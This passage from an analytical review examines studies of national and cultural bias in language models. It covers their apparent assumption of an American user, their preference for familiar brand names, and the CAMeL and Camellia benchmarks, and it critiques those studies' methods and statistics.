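The baseline for weekend trips was the ten cities that attract the most international visitors, eight in Asia and two in Europe. GPT-4o's ten most frequent suggestions were nine American cities and Barcelona. The list of most-visited cities is a poor baseline because people usually take weekend trips close to home. Asheville is an excellent suggestion for someone in Atlanta, but someone in Stockholm would have little use for either Asheville or Bangkok.

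Five of the top ten universities in the 2025 QS World University Rankings are European, four are American and one is Asian. GPT-4o named American universities 8.6 times as often as European ones, which seems inconsistent with that list. But ten universities are a small sample of the world's good universities, and many of the questions were about features the ranking does not measure, such as research parks.

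Tesla was every model's top recommendation for electric cars, although the researchers point out that the Chinese company BYD sells more of them than any other maker. At the time, Swedes could buy a BYD car but Americans could not. A model that left out BYD therefore didn't reflect world sales, but its recommendations were consistent with what Americans could buy.

### A taste for global brands or an assumed American user?

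Two explanations fit most of these results. The models may favour brands with worldwide reach, or they may assume the user is American (the US default). Recommendations of Tesla, Nike and Marriott fit both explanations, and so do recommendations of Samsung, which sells phones in America and nearly everywhere else.

Telecom recommendations can separate the two explanations. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended Verizon most often (in 88.0% and 85.5% of answers), and Verizon sells mobile plans only in the United States. A model that favours global brands should instead recommend a company such as Vodafone, which has customers in many countries. GPT-4o recommended T-Mobile most often, which is harder to classify. T-Mobile's American business is a separate company based near Seattle, but Germany's Deutsche Telekom owns most of it and uses the same brand in parts of Europe.

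The Asheville result also suggests that models assume an American user, as does an odd finding from the earlier version of the study. When Rienecker and colleagues asked about government-run healthcare, DeepSeek (95.2%) and Gemini (57.5%) chose the United States most often. Few people consider it the world leader in government-run healthcare, but an American asking about the subject probably wants to know about Medicare or Medicaid.

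Airlines are evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. A model that recommended only what suits an American would presumably favor Delta or United, but these models favored Emirates, Singapore Airlines and Qatar Airways. Reputation seems to matter where Americans can buy the foreign product.

The results from Parikh show a similar pattern in much newer models. None of the questions stated a country, and the 102 models most often named Verizon as a mobile carrier, Chase as a bank and Walmart as a supermarket. In 26 categories, the models' final pick differed from the brand they named first. American brands made up 21 of those first-named brands and 19 of the picks (counting T-Mobile and the project-management tool Trello as American). Many of the picks were much smaller companies. The models named Chase first but picked Ally Bank, and they similarly picked the Californian brewer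 Sierra Nevada over Heineken and Stumptown, a coffee roaster from Portland, Oregon, over Starbucks. An assumption that the user is American can explain why models would recommend Stumptown, but a preference for global reach can't.

Some of this may reflect a brand's fame rather than its country, since English-language text mentions Verizon far more than most foreign carriers. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose a real skincare brand over invented ones with the same specifications in all 670 trials.

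### How the questions may have shaped the answers

An English question is some evidence that the user lives in the United States, which has more native English speakers than any other country. The Swedish internet address was meant to remove American influence, but the model may not have received the address, and even if it did, the language of the question may have influenced it more. Żatuchin found that local firms appear far more often when the question is in their home language, which suggests that a Swedish version of ChoiceEval would give different results.

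The wording of the questions may also have been American. "Weekend getaway" is more common in the United States than in Britain, where people tend to say "weekend break" or "city break". GPT-4o wrote the questions, and if it assumes an American user when it answers, it may make the same assumption when it writes questions. The researchers checked the questions for correctness, but this would not necessarily catch American phrasing. GPT-4o was also one of the three models tested, and it extracted the recommendations from all the answers, although a human check makes serious extraction errors unlikely.

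The very small p-values don't resolve these concerns. The statistical test treats the nine types of user as nine observations, but the same model wrote all their questions in the same language. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the tilt holds across types of user, such as bargain hunters and technology enthusiasts, but not that it would hold for questions written by people in Sweden or India.

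### Does the model's home country matter?

The models did not consistently favour brands from their own countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had no Chinese brands among its ten favourites. Its favourite laptop maker was the American company Dell, while Google's Gemini favoured the Chinese company Lenovo. DeepSeek also favoured American over Asian running shoes more strongly than either American model did.

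Rienecker and colleagues describe DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as more balanced than the American models, and suggest that different training data could reduce the bias. In the comparison with all other countries, the difference from GPT-4o comes from only three topics, which are dating apps, weekend cities and social media. The unweighted average of the log ratios for the other eight topics is 0.38 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for DeepSeek, so on those topics DeepSeek leaned towards the United States at least as much. Even for weekend cities, DeepSeek recommended Paris most often.

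One Chinese model could be unusual, but a larger comparison of models' values also found that origin mattered little. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys on morals and values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On one survey, the model's origin had no detectable effect on this lean. On the other, Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers, but the effect was about a tenth as large as the overall lean. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the American lean only a little.

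Some studies do find favouritism towards the home country. *Do language models favor their home countries?* audited four models' attitudes to world leaders and found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. However, developers have reasons to control what a model writes about political leaders that don't apply to consumer products. Monaco and colleagues cite an audit in which models from the United States, Europe and China tended to favour domestic brands when ranking shopping items, although stating the user's location could change the ranking. They give no figures for the size of the effect. This result could be compatible with DeepSeek's answers in ChoiceEval, because ranking a list that already includes Chinese brands is a different task from coming up with names.

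Parikh tested whether models favour products from the company that made them. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. This favouritism did not extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

The largest reported difference between Chinese and American models comes from *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (Huang, Situ and Ye, 2026), whose authors have a commercial interest in the subject. The researchers analysed 1,909 answers from three Chinese and three American models to English questions about 30 brands, mainly of workplace software. The Chinese models named the Chinese brands in 96.8% of answers and the American models in 31.2%. The researchers work for OmniEdge (Zhizibianjie), a consultancy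 in Shenzhen, and their main example is a product also called Zhizibianjie, which the Chinese models named in 21 of 32 answers and the American models in none. The paper declares no conflict of interest but recommends an 18-month programme for brands that want models to mention them.

The Chinese models named more brands of every kind, which explains part of the 65.6-point gap for Chinese brands. They named Western brands in 81.3% of answers, compared with 72.1% for the American models. Subtracting that 9.2-point difference leaves a gap of about 56 points, which would still be very large if the measurements were sound.

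These results may not be reliable. Many of the questions already contained the brand's name, as in "What is [Brand]?", so a model could be counted as mentioning the brand just by repeating the question. The scoring also seems inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4o never mentioned Zhizibianjie, yet they quote a reply in which it says it has no information about Zhizibianjie. They also removed 891 of the original 2,800 question-model pairs because the text contained Chinese characters. Most of those pairs concerned Chinese brands, so the remaining brands may not be typical.

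Even with perfect scoring, the study could not establish its conclusion that training data caused the gap. At least one of the American models could search the web, so its answers depended partly on what its search tool found. The models also differ in size, instruction tuning and how many products they tend to list. Using the same English questions rules out the language of the question as an explanation, but not these other differences.

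In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) show how to test for missing information more directly. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 to predict the share prices and earnings of nearly 5,000 Chinese companies. The American model's predictions were less accurate. They were also more optimistic, which is the opposite of favouritism towards home. Its price predictions were higher than DeepSeek's by about 12.5% of the average actual price.

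Cao and colleagues then added summaries of Chinese news about each company to the prompt, and the gap between the models disappeared. They found no gap for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so the names alone did not trigger the optimism. They also found no significant gap for American companies, which both models presumably had plenty of information about. They conclude that GPT-4.1 lacked information, especially bad news that American media had not covered. Where the missing news was good, GPT-4.1 was too pessimistic. A similar experiment on brands would give both models the same facts about Chinese and American products and check whether their recommendations still differed.

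## Do models favour global brands or familiar names?

People write more about brands that sell in many countries, so a model's preference for Nike over Jmofs could be due to familiarity with the name rather than the brand's reach. If reach is the cause, the model should still prefer a global brand to a local one it knows well, but if familiarity is the cause, it should favour the two about equally.

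Familiarity could explain much of the models' preferences when real names are involved, but it can't explain everything, since Kamruzzaman and colleagues found GPT-4o's strongest preference in items without any brand names.

Familiarity also differs from popularity. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour things that are already popular with people. Familiarity bias is a model's tendency to favour names it learned in training over names it did not. Popularity and familiarity usually go together, but a brand that became popular after a model was trained would be unfamiliar to that model.

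The familiarity explanation assumes that models learn how famous a name is from how often it appears in their training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, using OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products, then gave the models pairs of these and asked which was more popular. For products, the rank correlation between the counts and the larger model's judgments was 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order.

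That figure overstates the support for this explanation, because the researchers kept only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned products in their sample. Among the most-mentioned 200 alone, the correlation was 0.43. The researchers also conclude that the judgments follow training text more closely than real-world popularity. This doesn't follow, because they compared both the judgments and Wikipedia page views with the mention counts but did not report the correlation between the judgments and the page views. Also, a model may not recommend a brand that it judges popular.

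### One real brand against nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend one skincare product from lists of ten, each with one product from a real brand and nine from invented brands such as Dermaluxe Hydrate. The real brand was CeraVe for moisturisers and cleansers, EltaMD for sunscreens and Paula's Choice for exfoliants. All ten products had the same price, active ingredients, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews, but each had its own short, neutral description. The user was always a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin, who asked in English or Chinese.

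GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash picked the real brand in all 670 trials. A model choosing at random would have picked it in about 67. The real brand was also chosen in all 213 trials with USB cables (Anker) and batteries (Duracell).

This dominance ended when the invented product had a higher rating. In contests between one real and one invented skincare product, the invented one won 6% of the time when the ratings were equal and 64% of the time when its rating was a tenth of a star higher. Chu and Hou drew a straight line between these two points and estimated that an advantage of 0.075 stars would make the contest even. They tested nothing in between, so the break-even point could be anywhere between zero and a tenth of a star.

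The models also differed widely around this average. With the extra tenth of a star, the invented brand won 92% of contests with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Larger rating advantages raised Claude's figure to no more than 42.5%, so it had no tipping point on ratings alone within the range tested.

However, Claude usually chose the invented product when its specifications were clearly better. A separate experiment included about 690 such contests, and the three models together chose the real brand in only 21. Even if Claude made all 21 of those choices, it picked the better product about nine times in ten.

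### How a tiebreaker can explain 1.2% of the variance

Chu and Hou describe the brand name as a tiebreaker, which decides the outcome when nothing else does. They varied a product's brand, its specifications and its position in a list of ten, and had the models rank the list. These are the average ranks over 14,395 trials, where 1 is the best and 10 the worst:

| Specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
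|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

The real brand name moved a product with medium specifications up four places but hardly affected the others. With an invented brand name, that product ranked close to 5.5, the average rank in a random order.

Variance is the average squared distance of the ranks from their overall mean. A factor "explains" the part of the variance that comes from differences between its group averages. In the table, the overall mean is 4.79. The averages for high, medium and low specifications are 1.00, 3.56 and 9.80, and the average of their squared distances from the overall mean is 13.6. The averages for real and invented brands are 4.04 and 5.53, each 0.75 from the overall mean, so their average squared distance is 0.75² = 0.56.

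Specifications therefore account for far more of the variance than brand does. Chu and Hou put the shares at 82.4% for specifications, 6.5% for position in the list and 1.2% for brand. (If the six cells of the table represent equal numbers of trials, the averages imply about 3% for brand, which is still small.)

Brand can account for only 1.2% overall and still dominate ties completely, because that figure covers all the trials, and specifications had already decided two-thirds of them. If the trials had included only medium products, specifications would have explained nothing and brand a great deal. The 1.2% therefore depends on this mix of trials and doesn't measure how much names matter to someone choosing between moisturisers that all have 4.5 stars and cost about the same.

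Another experiment fits the tiebreaker account well. When one invented brand's description cited a made-up clinical trial, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%, because the claim no longer set any product apart and the recommendations again depended on the name.

### Do models penalise invented names?

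Models might have chosen the real brand because they distrust unknown names rather than because they prefer known ones. Chu and Hou give two reasons to doubt this. If models distrusted unknown names, an invented brand should need a large advantage to win, but a small one was enough. A general penalty on unknown names should also be the same for every product, yet with the smallest rating advantage, invented brands won 43% of contests against Anker and 67% against Duracell.

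Neither reply settles the matter. The low threshold shows that any penalty is small, but even a small penalty can break a tie. When one known name competes with nine unknown ones, a bonus for the known name produces the same result as a penalty for the others. Anker and Duracell make different products, and models may give ratings more weight for batteries than for cables.

Monaco and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by comparing real brands with one another. For each of 24 Italian shopping questions, four models ranked five product pages taken from brands' own websites. The researchers changed only the names on one page. That page's average position was 3.21 under its own brand and 3.65 under an invented one, a drop of 0.44 places.

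They also put other real brands' names on the page, together with an invented product name. A lesser-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented one. A better-known brand, with at least four times as many Google searches, ranked only another 0.05 places higher, which was not a statistically significant gain.

These effects are far smaller than Chu and Hou's, as one would expect if models use names as tiebreakers, because the five pages described different products and so left few ties. The result is also mildly encouraging for local brands, since it suggests that a local brand the model recognises could compete with a more famous rival once the model has both product pages. However, Monaco and colleagues did not sort the brands by reach, and with only 24 questions they could have missed a small effect.

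*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated web shopping. Changing the name "Neutrogena" to the invented "Neutrovia" cut a product's likes among simulated shoppers from 468 to 332. The result covers only one brand, and it also doesn't show whether the shoppers favoured the familiar name or penalised the invented one.

### Which brands do models name without a list?

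Shoppers rarely give a model a list of ten products to choose from, so a brand usually appears in the answer only if the model names it unprompted. Malthouse and colleagues collected 1,200 lists that show which brands six models name, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The lists cover cat food, boat cruises, drills, hiking jackets and coffee makers. The prompt named only the type of product, and the models could not search the web.

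The researchers used two measures. Recommendation probability is the share of lists that include a brand. Mean reciprocal rank also reflects the brand's position. It is the brand's average score over all lists, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if the brand is missing.

Suppose a model produces four lists of drills. Brand A comes first in one list and third in another, and is missing from the other two. Its recommendation probability is 50% and its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/3 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.33. Brand B comes third in all four lists, so it has the same mean reciprocal rank but a recommendation probability of 100%.

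DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of drills, and DeWalt had the highest mean reciprocal rank. Craftsman did not appear in any of these lists. Other brands that never appeared included REI Co-op and Eddie Bauer for jackets, Freshpet for cat food and Virgin Voyages for cruises.

Popularity bias explains little of this if popularity is measured by salience, a survey score for a brand's prominence. Disney Cruise Line scored 111 for salience and Viking only 70, but Viking appeared in every list of cruises and Disney in almost none. However, the salience scores cover mainly the leading brands, which makes any relationship harder to see, and the scores for drills date from 2022.

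Google searches were a better predictor. Their correlation with mean reciprocal rank was 0.63, which corresponds to about 40% of the variance (0.63 squared). Advertising added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for searches, press coverage, online conversation and Wikipedia views.

The search data counted US searches for the brand together with the product, such as "Philips coffee maker". A brand can therefore be famous worldwide and still score low because few Americans look it up for that product. This may be why Philips and Braun were missing from the lists of coffee makers. If so, whether a brand is listed depends on how well known it is for a particular product in a particular country.

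Company size is another measure of popularity. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) compared the size of 47 companies in five fields, including consulting, payments and business software, with how often three models named them. Larger companies appeared more often, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The relationship was clear in payments and business software but uncertain in the other three fields. McKinsey was sixth by size among the ten consultancies but second in the recommendations.

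Parikh's results suggest that familiarity mainly helps a brand get onto the list. When a model was simply asked to name a brand, the one it gave also appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations. When the model then had to pick from a list that included this brand, it picked it 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random draw. In the three models that Parikh followed through training, the stage that teaches a model which of two answers is better tended to raise brands that had been less obvious before. This shift away from the most familiar names was weak, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.23.

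### Not knowing a brand and not naming it

A brand can be missing from an answer because the model learned too little about it, or because the question did not prompt the model to mention it. More information about the brand could help in the first case, while a more detailed question might be enough in the second. Researchers can check for the second case by adding hints to the question that don't name the brand.

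Malthouse and colleagues did this for Craftsman and L.L.Bean. First they described a buyer's needs, such as a drill for a hobbyist's home projects or a practical jacket for a teacher's field trips. Then they used phrases from each brand's marketing, which few real shoppers would type.

| Prompt | Lists with Craftsman | Lists with L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Product type only | 0% | 0% |
| Buyer's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
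| Brand's marketing language | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models evidently knew both brands. They also usually placed Craftsman low when they named it in response to a buyer's needs. Its mean reciprocal rank across all lists was 0.108. Dividing that by 0.354, the share of lists that included it, gives 0.31, which is typical of third or fourth place.

The 35.4% figure may be too high for ordinary requests. According to the paper's results section, these prompts came from a general set covering many kinds of buyer, but according to its limitations section, the researchers wrote them specially for the two brands. The marketing test can show that a model has learned about a brand but not that it hasn't, because a brand that stays missing might appear with different hints.

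*The Language of the Question Selects the Market* reports that ChatGPT named no Estonian supplier in six attempts when asked in English, from a connection in Tallinn, for accounting software for freelancers. Two of those answers said that the user was in Estonia and that Estonian tax and invoicing rules favoured a local system, but then listed five global products. When asked in Estonian, ChatGPT named the local firm Merit Aktiva every time.

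This looks like a failure to name firms that the model has learned about. However, ChatGPT may have searched the web and found different pages in each language, and the study could not rule this out. Żatuchin wrote both this study and *The Language Blind Spot*, so it does not independently confirm that paper. In the same study, ChatGPT named no local project-management software when asked in German from Berlin, although such products exist. The results do not show whether it had learned about them.

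### Can both results be right?

Chu and Hou found that models choose a well-known brand over unknown ones whenever the products are equal, while Malthouse and colleagues found that many well-known brands never come up. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model choosing from a list only has to recognise a name, but without a list it has to produce that name ahead of others it also knows.

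In a pilot test, Chu and Hou asked the models for their top five sunscreen brands. EltaMD appeared in every English list but in at most 20% of the Chinese ones, yet it won all its trials in Chinese. A brand that models seldom mention can therefore beat every invented rival, and Craftsman would probably do the same against invented drills.

The pilot also shows why "well-known brands win" is too broad a summary of Chu and Hou's experiment. In English, the real brands were ones the models already recommended every time, and Malthouse and colleagues show that models don't recommend many other household names that consistently.

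Neither study compares a real local brand with a real global brand that is equally familiar to the model. Chu and Hou's invented brands are unknown and have no global reach, so either could explain why they lost. Malthouse and colleagues recorded how visible brands were but not how many countries they sold in. If a model preferred the global brand when both were equally familiar, familiarity could not be the reason, while no preference would be evidence against a bias towards reach itself. Suitable pairs may be hard to find, because selling in many countries is one of the main reasons a brand gets written about.

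## Do models put Western names, food and drink into non-Western settings?

Older models often put Western items into non-Western settings. In Arabic sentences that only an Arab dish or name would fit, they rated a Western one as more likely in about half of comparisons. Four newer models, tested in nine Asian languages, did better but still preferred the Western item 30 to 40% of the time. Both tests sort items such as dishes and first names by culture rather than by how widespread they are worldwide.

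### Arabic sentences with a gap

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAMeL, a set of 628 Arabic sentences, each with a gap, and 20,368 Arab and Western entities to fill the gaps. The title refers to models that suggested alcohol in Arabic sentences about going for a drink after prayer. In much of the Arab world, going for a drink usually means coffee or tea.

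The entities are first names, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. The researchers took many of them from Wikidata, a public database. They found others by searching Arabic web pages for phrases such as "recipe of" or "sister named" and collecting the words that followed. Two native speakers then sorted the entities from the web pages by culture, using "Western" to mean Europe and North America.

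The sentences come from real posts on Twitter (now X), with the original item replaced with BLANK. In 250 of them, the context calls for an Arab item, as when a writer boasts of their Arab cooking and adds "today I made BLANK". The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint that BLANK was the worst thing the writer had ever eaten.

The Arab sentences test adaptation, meaning whether the model uses the hint. An ideal model would nearly always prefer the Arab item. The neutral sentences test the model's default, and the ideal default depends on the baseline. Equal treatment would mean choosing each culture half the time, but complaints about dinner written in Arabic are probably about Arab dishes more than half the time. Naous and colleagues point out that the best default also depends on the user, since some Arabic speakers live outside the Arab world.

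### How the bias score works

The researchers compare every Western item with every Arab item of the same type. With N Arab items and M Western ones, the score for a sentence is:

Score = (number of pairs in which P(Western item) > P(Arab item)) / (N × M)

P is the probability that the model assigns to an item filling the gap. The researchers then average the score over all sentences. A score of 0% means that the model always gives the Arab item the higher probability, 100% that it always gives the Western item the higher probability, and 50% that it favours neither overall.

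Suppose a model gives these probabilities for a sentence about Arab cooking (the numbers are invented):

| Arab dish | Probability | Western dish | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makloube | 0.004 | Lasagna | 0.090 |
| Mansaf | 0.003 | Ravioli | 0.001 |
| Kibbeh | 0.002 | Goulash | 0.0005 |

Lasagna beats all three Arab dishes, while ravioli and goulash beat none. The Western dish wins in 3 of the 9 pairs, so the score is 33%.

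If this model wrote one of the six dishes, it would write lasagna about 90% of the time (0.090 out of a total of 0.1005). The score still makes the model look as if it leans towards Arab food, because it counts the pairs in which the Western item is more probable and ignores how much more probable it is.

Another problem is that when a model breaks a name into pieces, CAMeL averages the pieces' probabilities. Suppose one dish's name is a single piece with a probability of 0.01, and another's is two pieces with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9. The second name has the higher average, about 0.45, although the model would write the whole name only 0.09% of the time (0.001 × 0.9). Later pieces are often easy to guess from the first, so averaging favours long names, which probably include many Western names spelled in Arabic letters.

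### What older models did in Arabic

Naous and colleagues calculated the score for 22 versions of models trained on Arabic text, some on Arabic alone and some on many languages. Here are seven of them:

| Model | Arab sentences | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2 (large, Arabic only) | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| ARBERT (Arabic only) | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| JAIS (Arabic and English) | 51.2% | 51.8% |
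| CAMeLBERT (Arabic only) | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5 (multilingual) | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| BLOOM (multilingual) | 63.5% | 61.7% |

GPT-3.5 and BLOOM showed the noticeable preference for Western entities that the paper describes, but eight of the 22 versions scored below 50% on the Arab sentences, meaning they preferred the Arab item slightly more often than not. Scores barely changed when the sentence called for an Arab item. No version's average differed by more than 3.3 points between the neutral and the Arab sentences, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM leaned slightly more towards Western items in the Arab ones. Putting a few Arab examples in front of the sentence lowered the score for most models, while adding the label "Arab" had little effect.

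Some of the detailed results are hard to believe. The larger version of XLM-R, a multilingual model, preferred churches to mosques in 84% of pairs, in sentences such as one about night prayers during Ramadan. GPT-3.5 preferred Western cities in 68% of pairs even when the sentence was about an Arab city. About six in seven of the Western cities on the list are North American. There are some 9,500 of these, so most must be small towns that few Arabic writers ever mention. Familiarity can't easily explain a preference for them, but averaging over the pieces of each name might, since rare foreign names tend to have more pieces.

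All of these models are old, and GPT-4 has no score because OpenAI did not release the probabilities needed to calculate it.

### Poor characters and misread names

In another experiment, the researchers asked several chatbots in Arabic for stories about characters with Arab or Western names, then compared how often each adjective appeared. Stories about Arab characters more often used "poor" and words meaning traditional, and many opened with the character's birth into a poor and modest family. Western characters were more often described as likeable or high-status, and the men were more often described as wealthy.

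The researchers looked at the 50 adjectives most typical of each group and picked out those that matched known stereotypes. This is a good way to find stereotypes, but it doesn't measure what share of the stories contained them.

Results for newer models are more mixed. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 15 of 19 models rated people with Arab names as more likely to be poor, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. Seventeen also rated them as more intelligent, significantly so in two. Models showed much stronger stereotypes when asked to write debates. According to *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), they attached "backwardness" to Arabs in 27 to 62% of cases in English, against a baseline of 20%, and almost never gave Western groups a negative role.

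CAMeL also tests how well models read text about Arab and Western entities. The researchers put both kinds of entity into the same sentences and asked models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral. Nearly all the models wrongly linked Arab entities with negative sentiment more often than Western ones, although overall accuracy hardly differed. Models were also better at spotting Western names in a sentence. The gap in F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100, was about 5 points for people's names and up to 20 for place names.

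### Nine Asian languages

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. Native speakers helped collect 19,530 entities and 2,173 passages with a gap, again mostly from social media. The researchers tested four open models: Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's Gemma 3 and Cohere's Aya Expanse.

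In sentences that called for a local item, the models gave the Western item a higher probability in 30 to 40% of pairs in most languages. This share varied by type of item, from about 5% for food in Chinese and Urdu to about 75% for authors in Japanese and Vietnamese. It was only slightly higher in neutral sentences, so the local context again had little effect.

A score of 30 to 40% also means that the models preferred the local item in most pairs, even though they adapted poorly. The lower score doesn't prove that models had improved since CAMeL, because the languages are different and so is the scoring. Camellia multiplies the probabilities of a name's tokens, which penalises long names, while CAMeL averaged them, which favoured long names.

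Naous and colleagues expect a good model to score between 0 and 5%, which is too strict for some of their sentences. One describes a famous snack from the Chinese city of Changsha that smells awful and tastes delicious, which is surely stinky tofu. The test fills the gap with randomly chosen Chinese dishes, so a model can reasonably rate a smelly French cheese as more likely there than Peking duck. Another sentence has a gap for the team that the Liaoning men's basketball team beat, but the clubs on the Chinese list play football.

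The sentiment results are evidence against a single pro-Western bias. Llama and Gemma tended to link Western items with negative sentiment, while Qwen often linked Asian items with positive sentiment, particularly in Indian languages. Both errors favour the Asian items, whereas the older models in CAMeL made errors that disfavoured Arab items.

In another test, the models had to find the name of a dish, person or place in a paragraph, and they usually did better with Asian items than Western ones. Qwen found 88% of the Japanese items in Japanese text but 70% of the Western ones. Vietnamese was an exception, with Llama finding 75% of the Vietnamese items and 88% of the Western ones. In English translations of the same paragraphs, most of the gaps shrank to between 1 and 5 percentage points.

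### Is the training text to blame?

A lot of Arabic text is about Western subjects. To measure this, Naous and colleagues took six collections of Arabic text that developers use to train models. On each, they trained a simple model that predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous three in that collection. They then gave these models the CAMeL sentences.

The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score, followed by those trained on international news and on general web pages. The models trained on local news and Twitter had the lowest scores. The researchers suggest that the web-page model scored high because many web pages are machine translations from languages such as English, but they did not test this. The Twitter model also had an advantage because the test sentences were tweets.

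This comparison shows that the collections differ, but not that the differences carry over to full-size models. The paper's scores give little sign that they do. mBERT was trained only on Wikipedia, supposedly the most Western source, yet it scored lower than all but one of the other multilingual versions. MARBERT, trained only on tweets, scored 49.3%, while ARBERT, trained on formal Arabic, scored 46.4%. Extra training on tweets raised the smaller AraBERT model's score by one point and lowered the larger one's by two. These models differ in other ways, and the gaps are small enough to be noise, but choosing less Western text evidently did not have a large effect.

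In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had better data for this question because they studied an OLMo model together with its training text. They asked the model about food and clothing in 110 cultures and checked whether its answers came from memorised links in that text. The model gave more memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the text, and none for some rare cultures. It also named a few extremely common items regardless of the culture. These results fit the familiarity explanation, at least for this model.

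Instruction tuning could contribute as well, though Aya, an instruction-tuned version of mT5, scored only two points above mT5 in CAMeL.

### Words with more than one meaning

Some of the apparent bias comes from the Arabic language itself. The name of the popular rice dish "makloube" also means "flipped" in Arabic, while "lasagna" written in Arabic letters only means lasagna. A model may therefore fail to recognise the Arab dish in a sentence where it would easily recognise the Italian one.

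Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested this with CAMeL-2, a larger set of 58,086 entities in both Arabic and English. Models again had to find an item in a passage. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 succeeded:

| Type of item | Arabic text: Arab items | Arabic text: Western items | English text: Arab items | English text: Western items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
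| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Football clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Dishes | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |

The large gaps in Arabic nearly disappear in English, with the same model, the same items and translations of the same passages. A general bias against Arab items would presumably appear in both languages. The same Llama model did better on local items than Western ones in Japanese, Korean and Hindi, so the direction of the gap depends on the language.

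To find the reason, Naous and Xu counted how often each item appears in mC4, a large public collection of web pages they used in place of the models' real training text, which the developers keep secret. Models did badly on very rare items, but also on Arab items that appear more than a million times, and the drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

Many of these very frequent items were ordinary words with several meanings. Among the most common Arab place names, the largest models found close to 90% of those with a single meaning but only about 70% of those with more than one. Accuracy was also lower for countries with a larger share of ambiguous names. The problem occasionally arises in English, where the Arab woman's name Asia is also the name of a continent.

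This complicates the familiarity explanation. A word count measures how often a word appeared in a model's training data, regardless of its meaning. The Arabic word for "flipped" is also the name of a dish, but most sentences containing it are not about food, so the count can overstate the model's familiarity with the dish.

Ambiguity can also change which item a model prefers. In Naous and Xu's bias scores, models preferred Western items most often when the Arab words were the most frequent ones. Models generally scored better in English than in Arabic, except on food and drink. In Camellia, however, the English versions of the Asian sentences had higher bias scores, between 40 and 70%. Testing in English therefore doesn't generally remove the bias.

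### Shared letters and the way models cut up words

Farsi, Urdu and several other languages use the Arabic script, which creates more ambiguity. The Arabic spelling of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for example, is also a Farsi word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and dishes whose spelling was common in these other languages, though people's names were less affected. But Farsi and Urdu have borrowed many Arabic words, so a spelling that is common in them may well have several meanings in Arabic too. The study doesn't separate the effect of overlap with other languages from the effect of multiple meanings within Arabic.

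Tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, may worsen the problem. It usually keeps common words whole and breaks up rare ones. A place name that is also a common word therefore reaches the model as the same single piece in both uses. Models did worst on single-piece names, especially ambiguous ones, and better on names cut into several pieces. The problem was worst in models with very large Arabic vocabularies, such as ARBERT, which has about 93,000 Arabic pieces.

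The evidence for tokenisation is weaker than the evidence for ambiguity. Naous and Xu compared ambiguous and unambiguous names within the same model, but to study vocabulary size they had to compare different models, which also differ in training text and design. Training the same model twice with different vocabularies would be a firmer test.

In Camellia's comparison of Qwen and Llama, the model with the larger vocabulary for a language had the lower bias score in that language. This was Qwen for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and Llama for Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. A larger vocabulary for a script probably reflects more training text in it, which helps even if very large vocabularies cause trouble with ambiguous words. This is a guess, because the developers do not publish the training text.

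None of this explains why older models portrayed Arab characters as poor. A word with two meanings might cause a model to make errors about a town, but it wouldn't cause the model to write that a character grew up poor. Naous and Xu left the causes of stereotypes and sentiment errors to later work.

### What "Western", "Arab" and "Asian" leave out

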